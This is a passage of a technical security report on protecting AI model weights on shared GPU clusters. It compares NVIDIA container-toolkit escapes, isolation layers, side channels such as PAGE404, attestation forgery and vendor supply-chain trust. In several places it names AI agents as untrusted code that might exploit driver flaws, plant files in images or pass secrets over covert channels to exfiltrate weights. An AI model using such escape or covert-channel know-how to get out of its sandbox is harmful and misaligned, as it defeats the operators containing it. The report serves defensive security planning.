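Amazon and NVIDIA disagree about how an attack would happen. NVIDIA's rating assumes an attacker with an ordinary account who needs nobody's help. AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives a score of 8.3 and assumes an attacker with no account who needs a legitimate user to act, such as by starting an image. Both attacks are possible in a cluster where researchers submit their own jobs and also use outside images. Amazon released its fixed package for Amazon Linux on July 20, almost three weeks after the disclosure.

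NVIDIA had released 1.19.1 in May, several weeks before it announced the flaw. NewReleases' *github NVIDIA/nvidia-container-toolkit v1.19.1* reproduces the list of changes, which covers display libraries, start-up services and default paths but mentions no security fix. Delaying the announcement gives users time to update, but an attacker could have found the fix by comparing the public source of 1.19.0 and 1.19.1. Operators who update only for announced security fixes had no reason to act until July.

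### The four escapes compared

CVE-2026-24260 is included here because NVIDIA lists code execution and higher privileges among its effects, although no public account demonstrates an escape.

| Flaw and score | Cause | Precondition | Fix | Affected mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 (9.0) | The toolkit checked paths in the image, and its own mounts then changed where they led | Someone starts a crafted image with GPU access | 1.16.2, which was incomplete; 1.17.4 | Legacy |
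| CVE-2025-23359 (8.3) | The same mounting step was still unsafe after the first fix | A crafted image; in 1.17.4, the operator must also have allowed compatibility libraries from containers | 1.17.4; GPU Operator 24.9.2 | Legacy |
| CVE-2025-23266 (9.0) | Privileged hooks inherited environment variables from the image | A crafted image and a hook that runs at the createContainer stage | 1.17.8; GPU Operator 25.3.1 | CDI only before 1.17.5; both from 1.17.5 to 1.17.7 |
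| CVE-2026-24260 (8.5) | A TOCTOU flaw that NVIDIA has not described further | An ordinary account, by NVIDIA's rating | 1.19.1; GPU Operator later than 26.3.1 | Not stated |

A host can have more than one version of the toolkit's code. The library libnvidia-container, which had the first two flaws, comes in separate packages, and before version 1.18 a host could combine an old library with a newer toolkit. Since 1.18 the packages have required matching versions. The GPU Operator also deploys its own toolkit, and cluster operators can override the version. An inventory should record the library and toolkit versions on each host, not just the version of the GPU Operator.

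### What changed when CDI became the default

Version 1.18.0 made CDI the default in October 2025. When a container starts, `nvidia-container-runtime` now generates a CDI specification and adds its contents to the container's own specification. runc then performs the mounts listed there. According to NewReleases' *github NVIDIA/nvidia-container-toolkit v1.18.0*, NVIDIA also added a background service that keeps CDI files up to date, so Docker and Podman can use them without further configuration.

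This removes the code behind CVE-2024-0132 and its bypass from the normal path. The list of files comes from the host, so the toolkit no longer has to search an untrusted image for libraries to mount from the host's side. This is an improvement because it eliminates a group of mistakes that NVIDIA had already failed once to fix.

But a CDI specification can also list hooks, and the toolkit still uses several to update the library index, create symbolic links to libraries and set up forward compatibility. These jobs require a host program to work on the container's files before the container starts, so the conditions for another escape remain. By default, NVIDIA no longer uses a hook that changed file permissions, which it had added to work around a bug in another runtime.

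Since version 1.18, operators have been able to reduce this risk further by turning off individual hooks when they generate a CDI specification. A lab that puts matching CUDA libraries in its images and never needs forward compatibility could turn off `enable-cuda-compat`. Turning off `update-ldcache` takes more testing, since programs may then fail to find the driver libraries.

Outside researchers are still looking at these hooks. The *nvidia / nvidia-container-toolkit* page on huntr, a site that pays for reports of flaws, lists a submission from May 22, 2026, about a TOCTOU race in how a CDI hook resolves symbolic links. huntr marked it as a duplicate, which suggests that someone else had already reported it. The submission's title resembles the description of CVE-2026-24260, but nothing on the page connects the two. Another report from that month, about the permissions hook, was still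 pending. These reports are unconfirmed and are better evidence of where researchers expect to find flaws than of how many exist.

Jobs can still use legacy mode instead of CDI after an upgrade to 1.18 or later. NVIDIA has deprecated legacy mode but continues to support it, and an older configuration file may select it. The separate program `nvidia-container-runtime-hook` also still used legacy mode by default in 1.18, and Docker's `--gpus` option can rely on that program alone.

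Many training clusters run their jobs with the scheduler Slurm, and some combine it with the container tool Enroot. Enroot calls `nvidia-container-cli` directly, as NVIDIA's notes on a bug in 1.17.7 mention. This bypasses `nvidia-container-runtime`, so a new default in that program does not affect these clusters. They may also miss part of the 1.17.4 fix, which added an option that makes `nvidia-container-cli` ignore libraries from the container. Wiz warns against disabling that option in production. Operators who use Enroot should check that it passes the option, or its replacement since 1.17.7, `--cuda-compat-mode=disabled`.

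The new default also brought ordinary bugs. Version 1.18.2 fixed one that gave a container access to every GPU on the host when its settings specified none. NVIDIA did not present this as a security flaw, but on a shared host it could have let a job that needed no GPU send requests to the driver. Operators who rely on the toolkit to withhold GPUs should test this after each update by starting a container that requests none and checking it for GPU device files. NVIDIA has since prepared a release candidate for version 1.20.0, according to its source repository.

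### Is a lab that builds its own images safe?

A lab that builds all its own images might argue that these flaws concern cloud providers, because it would not attack itself. Red Hat argues similarly in *CVE-2025-23359* that an attacker needs a specially crafted image, and that none of the images it signs are crafted that way. It therefore rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical", and called the use of unsigned images from an attacker "not typical".

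A lab that refuses outside images does avoid the most exposed case, a shared host that runs customers' own images. The argument's weakness is that the lab's staff write only a small part of what goes into the lab's "own images".

Most builds start from a base image someone else published, often with CUDA and PyTorch already installed. The new image inherits the base's files and environment variables. An attacker needed one variable and one library file to exploit CVE-2025-23266, so a poisoned base image could have carried the attack into every image the lab built on it. Packages that the build downloads can also add files and symbolic links. If the lab then signs the resulting image, the signature covers the attacker's additions too.

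A lab can reduce this risk by fixing the exact version of each base image and inspecting the finished image, not just the build instructions. Warning signs include variables that affect how programs load libraries and unexpected links in directories that the toolkit handles. Trend Micro recommends scanning images automatically and blocking dangerous ones before deployment. Such scans detect published techniques, so they would have been little help against CVE-2025-23266 before May 2025, when hardly anyone outside Wiz knew what to look for.

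Insiders are harder to defend against. NVIDIA rates CVE-2025-23266 and CVE-2026-24260 as exploitable from an ordinary account without help from other users, and most researchers on a cluster have such an account. If researchers can build and run the lab's images, then a dishonest employee, someone with an employee's stolen password, or an AI agent with permission to build them could put anything in one. The lab could accept only images from a central build service and require a second person to approve changes to the build instructions. This slows research, and a reviewer may not see the significance of a single odd variable or link.

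The objection is strongest for jobs that load outside code after they start. By then the hooks have finished, so a malicious package that a job downloads cannot influence how the toolkit set up that container. To exploit the toolkit, the code would have to affect a later start. It might do so if the lab saves the running container as a new image or restarts a stopped Docker container, since both preserve changes to the container's files. Deleting each container after use and starting the next one from a signed image closes both routes, but does not protect the weights that the job itself has loaded.

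## Choosing an isolation layer between GPU workloads and the weights

Even with every known toolkit flaw fixed, all GPU containers on a host can still send requests to the same NVIDIA kernel driver. Stronger isolation either filters those requests or moves the driver somewhere an intruder can do less damage with it. An isolation layer can limit what else an intruder reaches from a compromised program, but it can't protect weights that the program has already loaded.

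### Plain containers

A plain container relies on the host's Linux kernel to hide other jobs' files and processes, so one job can't simply open another's files. The operator has to trust that kernel, the NVIDIA kernel driver and the toolkit's hooks, all on the host, as well as the GPU's firmware. The container does not stop an attacker with only an ordinary account from exploiting a driver flaw such as CVE-2026-24187.

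Containers are popular because they barely slow GPU workloads. A containerized program still submits GPU work through the doorbell without calling the kernel, and network adapters can still reach GPU memory directly.

### gVisor's filter on driver requests

gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, the "sentry", is an ordinary process that answers most of the program's system calls itself. Its developers wrote it in Go, a memory-safe language. A program in the container has little direct contact with the host's Linux kernel, so most flaws in that kernel are out of its reach.

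The sentry cannot operate a GPU, so it has to pass driver requests on to the host. The design document, gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), describes the steps:

1. The program sends a request to what looks like an NVIDIA device file, and the sentry receives it.
2. The sentry copies the request's parameters, and everything they point to, into its own memory.
3. It sends the request to the real driver, using the copies.
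4. It copies the results back to the program.

The program reads and writes its data in GPU memory through direct mappings instead of this route, which is why gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* can advertise near-native performance.

The sentry forwards only the kinds of request its developers have implemented, so workloads cannot reach much of the driver, including its graphics code. They can still reach flaws in the code that handles requests CUDA needs. gVisor's designers could not estimate how many past driver flaws their filter would have blocked, because NVIDIA had published too little about them. Google Cloud's documentation page *GKE Sandbox* warns that the service, which is built on gVisor, does not mitigate all NVIDIA driver vulnerabilities.

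An attacker who takes over the sentry still faces a filter that Linux applies to the sentry's own requests. That filter can check the type of a request but not the parameters in memory, where NVIDIA's driver expects many of its commands. gVisor also adds no separation between programs that share a GPU, and Google Cloud advises against letting sandboxes take turns on one. The container toolkit is another weak point, since its vulnerability CVE-2024-0132 also affected gVisor.

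gVisor has to track driver versions because the sentry needs the exact layout of every request it copies. It must know how long each structure is and which fields are pointers. NVIDIA does not promise to keep these layouts stable. If a new driver added a field, a sentry built for the old layout might copy too little or mistake a number for an address. The source file gVisor's *nvproxy.go* therefore allows only driver versions that the developers know to be supported, and gVisor (2023) gives a command that lists them.

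gVisor can delay security fixes, because an operator may have to wait for a gVisor release that accepts NVIDIA's patched driver. Google Cloud keeps the latest and default drivers compatible on its own service, but a lab that runs gVisor itself has to check each update. gVisor also lacks native support for some features of large clusters. Google Cloud lists RDMA, which lets network adapters access memory directly, and IMEX, which lets GPUs in different hosts share memory over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs.

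### Dividing one GPU

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), one of two ways NVIDIA offers to split a GPU among several tenants, divides the hardware into instances with their own computing units and memory. Containers that use these instances still share the host's kernel driver. MIG therefore limits interference on the GPU, but a driver flaw is as dangerous as it is with plain containers.

NVIDIA's virtual GPU software (vGPU) gives each tenant a virtual machine with its own copy of the driver. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that driver gains control of the virtual machine, not the host. But every tenant depends on the host's Virtual GPU Manager, the program affected by the critical flaw CVE-2026-47574. Operators can combine vGPU with MIG by backing each virtual GPU with a MIG instance.

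vGPU takes more administration. According to Cozystack's *NVIDIA vGPU for Virtual Machines*, NVIDIA does not distribute the guest driver publicly, so operators need access to its enterprise portal. On current data center GPUs, NVIDIA supports vGPU only through SR-IOV, a standard that makes one device appear as several.

### PAGE404: leaks between MIG instances

Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, showed that a program in one MIG instance can learn what a neighbor is doing. They attacked NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a 72-core Arm CPU and a Hopper GPU so closely that the GPU can use the CPU's memory directly. Hardware counters record how often the GPU accesses each 2 MB region of that memory. When a region's count reaches a threshold, 256 by default, the counter alerts the kernel driver, which moves the most recently used 64 KB page into the GPU's faster memory.

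The researchers modified the open kernel modules to work out how the counters behave. They found that all MIG instances share 256 counters, arranged in eight sets of 32. The attacks needed only an ordinary user's rights. In one method, a tenant accesses enough memory to push a neighbor's counter out of its set, and the neighbor notices that its page fails to move. The other measures how long a page takes to move, because the shared driver responds more slowly when it is busy with another tenant.

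| Goal | Result |
|---|---|
| Send data secretly through the counters | 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors; 15,500 with about 5% errors |
| Send data secretly through delays | 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors, but only about half of runs succeeded |
| Identify which of 20 language models a neighbor is running | Up to 94% correct |
| Do the same after training the classifier at another cloud provider | 72% correct |
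| Estimate how many tokens a small model processed | Off by 4.6 tokens on average |
| Identify which of 25 CPU programs is running | Up to 89% correct |

None of these attacks reads a neighbor's weights or prompts, and the secret channels need a cooperating program at each end. At 8,500 bits per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 30 years to send, but a 256-bit encryption key would take 0.03 seconds. The realistic danger is that a compromised job without network access passes a key to one that can reach the network.

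The token estimate assumed the model handled one prompt at a time, which a busy server would rarely do. Nazaraliyev and colleagues also tested only the GH200, and a GPU in an ordinary H100 server does not have the same link to the CPU's memory.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue, because the leaks are coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. The researchers replied that their attacks do not require a shared NVLink. They propose dividing the counters between MIG instances and isolating each tenant's use of the driver. vGPU would give each tenant a separate driver, but NVIDIA does not support it on Arm, and the researchers have not tested whether similar delays would appear in the Virtual GPU Manager.

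### A virtual machine with a whole GPU

Linux can hand a physical GPU to a virtual machine through VFIO. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* describes an experimental version of this. The host binds the GPU to VFIO instead of NVIDIA's driver, and `nvidia.ko` and `nvidia-uvm.ko` load in the virtual machine's own kernel. The IOMMU, which must be on, confines the GPU to the memory the host has assigned to that machine.

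If a job in such a machine exploits a use-after-free in the driver, it gains control of the guest kernel. It can then read every process in the virtual machine and everything in its GPU, and steal any weights there. But the attacked driver is not in the host's kernel, the guest cannot address other machines' memory, and the IOMMU stops the GPU from reaching that memory. GPUBreach's last step would likewise have given root only in the guest.

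To go further, the attacker needs a flaw in the hardware or in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. *From Hypervisor to Container*, a survey by Baviskar, Sanoj R and Nath (2026), cites past escapes that used flaws in the hypervisor QEMU's software imitations of an old graphics card and network card. It also describes a testing tool that found 35 previously unknown flaws in QEMU and VirtualBox. GPU jobs don't need imitations of old hardware, so operators should remove these imitations.

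Some NVIDIA software may also remain on the host. On servers that connect GPUs through NVSwitch chips, the host can run NVIDIA's Fabric Manager, which sets the routes between the GPUs. If several virtual machines share those switches, their isolation from each other depends partly on Fabric Manager.

A GPU assigned in this way serves one virtual machine and sits idle when that machine has no GPU work. The operator also has to keep the driver modules matched to the guest's kernel. Docker's users have to rebuild their driver bundle each time they upgrade the sandbox software. For training, an active IOMMU complicates direct transfers between GPUs and network adapters.

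The word "passthrough" can mislead buyers. NVIDIA (2026) uses it for OpenShell, its sandbox for AI agents, to mean that the GPU device appears inside a container. OpenShell restricts the agent's files and network connections, but a container that uses the host's GPU device still sends requests to the host's kernel driver. An operator can tell whether a workload uses the host's driver by checking which kernel has loaded `nvidia.ko`.

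### A separate machine for each tenant

Giving each tenant a whole physical machine prevents a driver or hypervisor flaw on one machine from directly exposing another tenant. It also removes leaks through shared hardware, which, according to gVisor's *Security Model*, can affect code whether it runs natively, in a sandbox or in a virtual machine.

Tenants on separate machines may still share a network, storage and a job scheduler. The provider also keeps its management access, so separate machines don't protect a tenant from the people who run them. A machine may also pass from one tenant to another, so the operator has to wipe its storage and GPU memory and check its firmware in between. The main drawback is idle capacity, because a small job occupies a large server.

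### Confidential computing from start-up to transfer

Confidential computing protects a job from its host. NVIDIA's version depends on a similar feature in the CPU, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the host does not have. Gu and colleagues traced how an H100 joins such a machine:

1. NVIDIA's kernel driver, running inside the virtual machine, supplies the GPU's firmware. The GPU checks the signatures and starts it.
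2. The driver and the GSP agree on a secret and derive 44 keys from it, with separate keys for different kinds of traffic.
3. A firewall in the GPU blocks the host from a protected region of GPU memory and from most control registers.
4. A verifier in the virtual machine requests and checks an attestation report.
5. If the report passes, the user can mark the GPU as ready for work.

NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each GPU at the factory. When the GPU starts, it combines its secret with measurements of its firmware to create another key, which signs the attestation report. To check the report, the verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, so a tampered driver cannot substitute a false one. It then checks with NVIDIA's online service that the certificates are still valid, and compares the measurements in the report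 with the values NVIDIA publishes for that firmware version. A locked-down cluster cannot reach these services directly, so the lab needs another way to obtain current certificate statuses and reference measurements.

The CPU issues a separate report about the software that started in the virtual machine. A lab can keep its weights encrypted and release the key only after both reports pass.

Even while the job runs, the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's encrypted memory, so software in the virtual machine encrypts the outgoing data again and places it in a staging buffer in memory the host can read. The GPU fetches the data, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into its protected region. Results return the same way. A value that changes with each transfer stops the host from replaying old data.

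*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) explains that the firewall, not encryption, protects GPU memory, which is why computation on the GPU runs at almost full speed. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who can physically probe the memory chips.

The kernel driver is inside the protected area and negotiates the keys, so the design depends on it. If a malicious program in the virtual machine exploits a driver flaw, it can take the weights despite the encryption. Attestation would not reveal this, because the reports describe only how the system started.

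### What attacks on confidential computing have shown

Most of the weaknesses that Gu and colleagues found concern coordination between the virtual machine and the GPU. Positions in the queues between the driver and the GSP are unencrypted, so the host can change them and might use this to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The signals sent to the driver when a memory wipe finishes are also unprotected, so a host could interfere with them. The researchers recommend encrypting both the positions and the signals.

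They did not demonstrate theft of a model. They tested one H100 at a time because their system did not support confidential computing across several GPUs, so their tests do not cover the multi-GPU setup that a large model needs.

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues demonstrated a more damaging attack, summarized in *TEE.fail* (2026), that lets someone with physical access to a server forge the evidence that attestation relies on. Their device, built for less than $1,000, sits between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic. According to The Hacker News (2025), this was the first such attack on DDR5, the memory in current servers. The attacker must also control the host's operating system kernel. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as taking three minutes.

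Intel's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. Chuang and colleagues used the resulting patterns to recover an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine. They could then use the key to sign a report for a virtual machine that had no protection. They also presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications built on dstack, a toolkit for confidential virtual machines, accepted the evidence and ran unprotected.

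The GPU's report was genuine, but it did not prove that the GPU belonged to the machine presenting it, so the researchers did not need to break NVIDIA's GPU or extract its key. A lab that relied on such reports when sending its weights to a rented server could send them to an attacker.

Intel and AMD consider physical attacks like this out of scope, and Intel says it cannot change the memory encryption in existing CPUs with an update. A lab can reduce the risk by accepting reports only from CPUs that it knows are in a secure building. But the lab must then partly trust the building's owner, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. An attacker who can place someone inside a cloud provider, like the one in the SL5 threat model, could easily afford the $1,000.

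Yin and Wang found another gap in attestation on servers with NVIDIA's B300 GPUs. Several confidential virtual machines can share the NVSwitch connections, in groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. The host runs Fabric Manager and sets the routes. A tenant can check the GPUs and some signs of connection health, but attestation does not yet cover Fabric Manager or its routing tables.

### What confidential computing costs

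Two companies that work on confidential computing published measurements in 2026 of how much it slows GPU workloads, and their results differ widely. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested eight B200 GPUs for Confidential.ai in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Inference lost about 1 to 3 percent of its speed when well configured, but could lose 30 to 40 percent with standard software settings. Yin and Wang, of Phala, measured losses of 13 to 27 percent on the B300.

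Configuration explains much of the difference. Matrix multiplication on the B300 ran at 99.8 percent of normal speed, but every transfer between the virtual machine and the GPU added a fixed delay, and transfers could not overlap. Standard inference software relies on overlapping many small transfers. Turning off one scheduling option recovered 57 percent of the lost speed in one test. A redesigned loader cut the load time for a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4 seconds.

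Asad and Grunseid measured a 10 to 13 percent performance loss when training on eight GPUs and attributed it entirely to encrypted communication between them. Neither company measured traffic between servers, so the performance loss on a large training cluster is unknown. Training is also harder to tune in this mode because NVIDIA disables detailed GPU profiling to prevent leaks.

### The layers compared

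| Layer | Code the operator or tenant still trusts | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Plain container | Linux kernel, NVIDIA kernel driver and toolkit on the host; GPU firmware | One driver or toolkit flaw can expose every job on the host |
| gVisor | Sentry, NVIDIA kernel driver and any toolkit code on the host; GPU firmware | Driver flaws in the requests that CUDA needs; toolkit flaws |
| MIG with containers | Same as a plain container, plus the GPU's partitioning | Driver flaws; leaks such as PAGE404 |
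| vGPU | Hypervisor and Virtual GPU Manager on the host; driver in each guest; GPU firmware | A flaw in the manager can expose all tenants on the host |
| Virtual machine with a whole GPU | Hypervisor on the host, and Fabric Manager on some servers; driver in the guest; GPU firmware | Everything in the guest; hypervisor escapes |
| Separate machine | All software on the machine, but only for its own tenant; the provider's management systems | Everything on that machine; shared networks and storage; leftovers from an earlier tenant |
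| Confidential computing | CPU and GPU security firmware; driver and CUDA libraries in the guest; Fabric Manager on some servers | Flaws inside the guest; physical attacks and forged attestation; the host can still shut the job down |

### A synchronous training run

In a synchronous training run, thousands of GPUs exchange results at every step, and a delay on one holds up the others. A lab training on its own machines should generally give the run whole hosts and use plain containers with tightly controlled images. gVisor doesn't support RDMA natively, which rules it out for most such runs, and MIG isn't useful when the job needs every GPU in full.

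A virtual machine would keep an intruder away from the host's management software but do little to protect the weights, which would be in the same guest as the compromised job. If the performance loss measured on eight GPUs also held for a cluster of 100,000, confidential computing would take up the capacity of 10,000 to 13,000 GPUs. A lab might still accept that loss on rented machines if it did not trust the provider, but it should measure the loss across servers first.

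This choice leaves the weights exposed to any driver flaw that code in the job can exploit. The lab therefore needs to restrict outbound traffic with equipment outside the hosts, so that a compromised kernel cannot turn the restriction off. It should also keep other jobs off those hosts during the run.

### An inference fleet

An inference fleet runs many copies of a finished model, so a compromise of any one host can expose the weights. Each copy should have its own virtual machine with whole GPUs. The lab can then replace a compromised guest without trusting anything inside it, and a driver flaw in one guest doesn't give an attacker direct access to other jobs on the host.

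On rented machines, confidential computing is worth adding. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, it slowed a 229-billion-parameter model by about 1.5 percent on four GPUs and about 3 percent on eight. The lab would have to budget for the tuning needed to reach such figures, and it should release the weights only to CPUs on its approved list. On the lab's own machines, confidential computing mainly protects against administrators, so the case for it depends on how many people have administrator access.

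The serving software remains the most exposed part, because it processes prompts from outside while holding the weights. If a malicious prompt exploits a flaw in it, the attacker is already inside the encrypted area.

### A pool for AI agents

Agents that run code they have written can send any request the driver accepts, including malformed ones that no ordinary program would produce. The best place to run them is a disposable virtual machine with a whole GPU, on a host that holds no valuable weights. The model that directs the agent can run elsewhere and communicate with it over a restricted network connection. An agent that exploits a driver flaw then gains control of a virtual machine that contains little more than its own work.

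Giving every agent a GPU would be expensive, and much of an agent's work is editing files and running ordinary tests, which don't need one. An agent can do this work in a gVisor sandbox that has no GPU and starts in milliseconds, and submit GPU programs to the virtual machines only when needed.

MIG would let more agents share the hardware, but if they run in containers, the kernel driver stays on the host. PAGE404 also showed that two cooperating programs can communicate between MIG instances, so on a GH200 an agent without network access might pass secrets to one that has it. vGPU would put the driver in each guest, but the operator would have to trust the Virtual GPU Manager. Confidential computing helps little here, because the code the operator distrusts would be inside the protected machine, and the encryption would hide its activity from the host.

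## Checking that a release is genuine, and how far to trust the vendor

Malicious code in the driver or the CUDA libraries could reach a job's weights despite any of these isolation layers. An operator can check that a file came from NVIDIA and that nobody altered it on the way, but it is much harder to find out whether someone at NVIDIA put something harmful in it.

### How NVIDIA's code arrives

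The usual checks rely on hashes and signatures. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. A signature ties the hash to a private key that only the publisher should have, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. NVIDIA's code reaches a cluster by at least seven routes, and each route has different checks.

| Route | Who signs | How the buyer checks | What a valid check leaves open |
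|---|---|---|---|
| Driver installer (the `.run` file) | NVIDIA publishes a hash; an HTTPS certificate identifies its website | Compare the hash; the installer's `--check` option finds damaged downloads | An intruder on the website could replace both the file and the hash |
| Linux distribution packages | The distribution | The package tool checks automatically | Whether the NVIDIA files were clean when the distribution packaged them |
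| NVIDIA's package repositories | NVIDIA | The same tools, once an administrator has installed NVIDIA's public key | Whether that key was really NVIDIA's |
| NVIDIA's container registry | NVIDIA, for images it has signed | A tool such as Cosign, with NVIDIA's public key | Whether the other software in the image is safe |
| Python packages with CUDA libraries | PyPI, the main package index, requires no publisher's signature | Compare the hash that PyPI lists | Who built the file, and from what |
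| Cloud machine images | Usually no signature that the buyer can check; the provider controls the publishing account | Confirm the image's number and the account that owns it | What the image contained when the provider built it |
| Firmware | NVIDIA | The GPU checks it while starting | Flaws, and whether the version is current |

On Ubuntu and Debian, the package tool apt checks one signature on an index that lists the hash of every package. A single package file copied out of the repository usually can't be verified unless the signed index is copied with it. Packages for Red Hat and SUSE systems normally carry their own signatures. Administrators can disable either check with one setting (`gpgcheck=0` for Red Hat's tools, `[trusted=yes]` for apt) and sometimes do to get past an error, so a lab should search its hosts for these settings.

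Installing a public key for the first time is risky, and so is replacing one. When NVIDIA replaced the key for its CUDA repositories in April 2022, machines with the old key reported errors until someone installed the new one. An administrator facing hundreds of these errors may accept any key they find on a web page. It is safer to confirm the new key's fingerprint through a second channel, such as the lab's support contact at NVIDIA.

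Container images have names such as `pytorch:latest`, which the publisher can point at a different image at any time. Each image also has a digest, a hash that identifies its exact contents. Job files should specify the digest, because a lab that verifies an image's signature on Monday and pulls the same name on Friday may run something it never checked.

PyTorch's standard Linux packages for NVIDIA GPUs install CUDA libraries as separate Python packages, which carry no publisher's signature. A lab that checks its kernel driver carefully may therefore still have no signature to check for cuBLAS, the library that reads every weight matrix. Attackers can also exploit package names. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI, and for several days pip, Python's installer, installed it for people who wanted the package of the same name from PyTorch's own index.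 Pip can refuse any file whose hash is not on a list the lab has prepared. This ensures that every machine gets the same file, but it doesn't protect the lab if the file was already malicious when the list was made.

Cloud machine images often come with the driver installed. A script that searches for an image by name, without specifying the owner's account, can pick up a lookalike that a stranger published. Even with the right image, the customer relies on the provider to have checked NVIDIA's files before adding them to the image.

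Firmware is the only one of the seven that the hardware checks, and the only one a lab cannot sign with its own key. The GPU accepts only firmware signed by NVIDIA, so a lab that found a flaw in the GSP firmware could not run its own fix. Old firmware keeps its valid signature, so unless the GPU refuses earlier versions, an intruder with root could reinstall one with a known flaw. Recording the hashes of the firmware files on each host helps detect this, as long as the check runs from somewhere the intruder does not control.

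### Secure Boot and who holds the key

Secure Boot extends signature checks to the host's start-up. The server's firmware checks a small loader called shim, which Microsoft signs for most Linux distributions. Shim checks the boot loader and the kernel, usually against the distribution's key. On most major distributions, the kernel then refuses to load any module, including NVIDIA's, that isn't signed with a key it trusts.

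The protection that module signing gives depends on who can use the signing key. Canonical, which publishes Ubuntu, builds and signs NVIDIA modules for its own kernels. Its users therefore don't need to add a key, but they must trust Canonical's build machines as well as NVIDIA.

Many other hosts use a tool called DKMS to compile the driver's modules automatically whenever the kernel changes. DKMS is often configured to sign the modules with a private key stored on the same host, in a file that root can read. An intruder who becomes root can then sign and load a malicious module, so Secure Boot provides little protection against that intruder. Hosts cloned from one disk image may also share a key, in which case a module signed on one will load on the others.

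A lab that builds its own modules from source can avoid this by signing them on a separate build machine and giving the hosts only the public key. Ideally, the private key is kept in a hardware device from which it can't be extracted. NVIDIA's installer can sign with a key the lab supplies, or generate a new key pair and delete the private key after signing.

A host accepts a new key only after someone confirms it on the console during the next restart. This is meant to stop an intruder who has root but no console access. But data center servers usually have a management controller that provides the console over a network, so an attacker with that controller's password could also confirm the key.

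A genuine, signed driver can still be dangerous. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* cites the Robinhood and BlackByte ransomware as examples of "bring your own vulnerable driver" attacks on Windows, in which intruders install a legitimate driver to exploit a flaw in it. An intruder with root on a Linux host could likewise load an old NVIDIA module that the lab signed before NVIDIA fixed CVE-2026-24187. The lab can prevent this by signing later releases with a new key and removing the old key from every updated host.

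### The Lapsus$ theft

In February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's network. NVIDIA confirmed that the intruders took employee passwords and some proprietary information, according to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022). The group claimed to have about a terabyte of files, including source code and documentation for GPU drivers, but NVIDIA did not confirm the amount.

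Krebs on Security obtained some chat logs from Lapsus$, which was not a state operation, and describes a teenage leader who cared more about stealing source code from large technology companies than about ransom. On March 1 the group threatened to publish NVIDIA's drivers unless the company made them open source, according to Vumetric's *Nvidia’s Stolen Code-Signing Certs Used to Sign Malware* (2022). NVIDIA released its open kernel modules ten weeks later, but the demand probably did not cause the release, because NVIDIA had already been moving driver work into the GSP for about a year.

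The leaked files included two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates. Anyone who had them could sign a Windows program so that it appeared to come from NVIDIA. Both had expired, but Windows still loaded drivers signed with them. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explains that Windows makes an exception for expired certificates issued before July 29, 2015.

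Within days, security researchers found malware with NVIDIA's signature in VirusTotal, a public collection of suspicious files. The samples included remote-access programs and Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords. In a real intrusion, attackers also used a malicious driver signed with one of the certificates. Sophos later found a closely related driver with a different signature in another attack.

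None of this is evidence that anyone tampered with a data center driver. The people who used the certificates wrote their own malware and had to get it onto each victim's machine. Linux does not accept those Windows certificates for kernel modules. The GPU checks its firmware against a different key, and none of these accounts lists that key among the stolen files.

The theft shows that a group with far less money than the attacker in the SL5 threat model could take signing material and apparently driver source code from NVIDIA. Some of that code may belong to components that NVIDIA still keeps closed, in which case attackers have been able to study code that customers cannot read. The public learned a good deal about this break-in because Lapsus$ wanted attention, whereas an intruder who planned to alter a driver would try to stay hidden.

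Such an intruder would not need to steal a key, because the vendor would sign the malicious code along with everything else its build machines produce. This happened in 2023 to 3CX, which makes telephone software. The attackers got in through a tampered trading program, and MITRE's *Subvert Trust Controls* records that the program had a valid signature in the name of its developer, Trading Technologies. Customers of 3CX then received malware in the company's own signed application, and checking the signature would not have revealed it.

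### The investigation of November 2026

A different concern about NVIDIA's security arose in November 2026, after news reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. On November 8 NVIDIA's board opened an independent investigation and said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised the company's secrets. Huang resigned a few days later. The board reinstated him on November 23, and NVIDIA said senior US officials had given it information that made it confident his return posed no national security risk.

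*Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that President Trump said the attorney general had confirmed the same thing. Neither the board nor the government has published the information behind these assurances, and the investigation is still open.

The reports give an operator no reason to distrust a particular release, because they do not concern NVIDIA's source code, build machines or signing keys. They are relevant because the SL5 threat model includes attempts to place or recruit someone inside a vendor, and outsiders cannot judge how well NVIDIA's internal controls would withstand such an attempt. A chief executive would not normally sign a driver, but a lab could reasonably ask NVIDIA how many people must approve a release before anyone can sign it, and whether one senior person can override them.

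### Did NVIDIA build in a way to control its GPUs?

In the summer of 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a modified version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the CAC was concerned about "tracking and positioning". Heise's *Nvidia's response to China* reports that the regulator also accused NVIDIA of building in kill switches, which would let someone disable the chips remotely.

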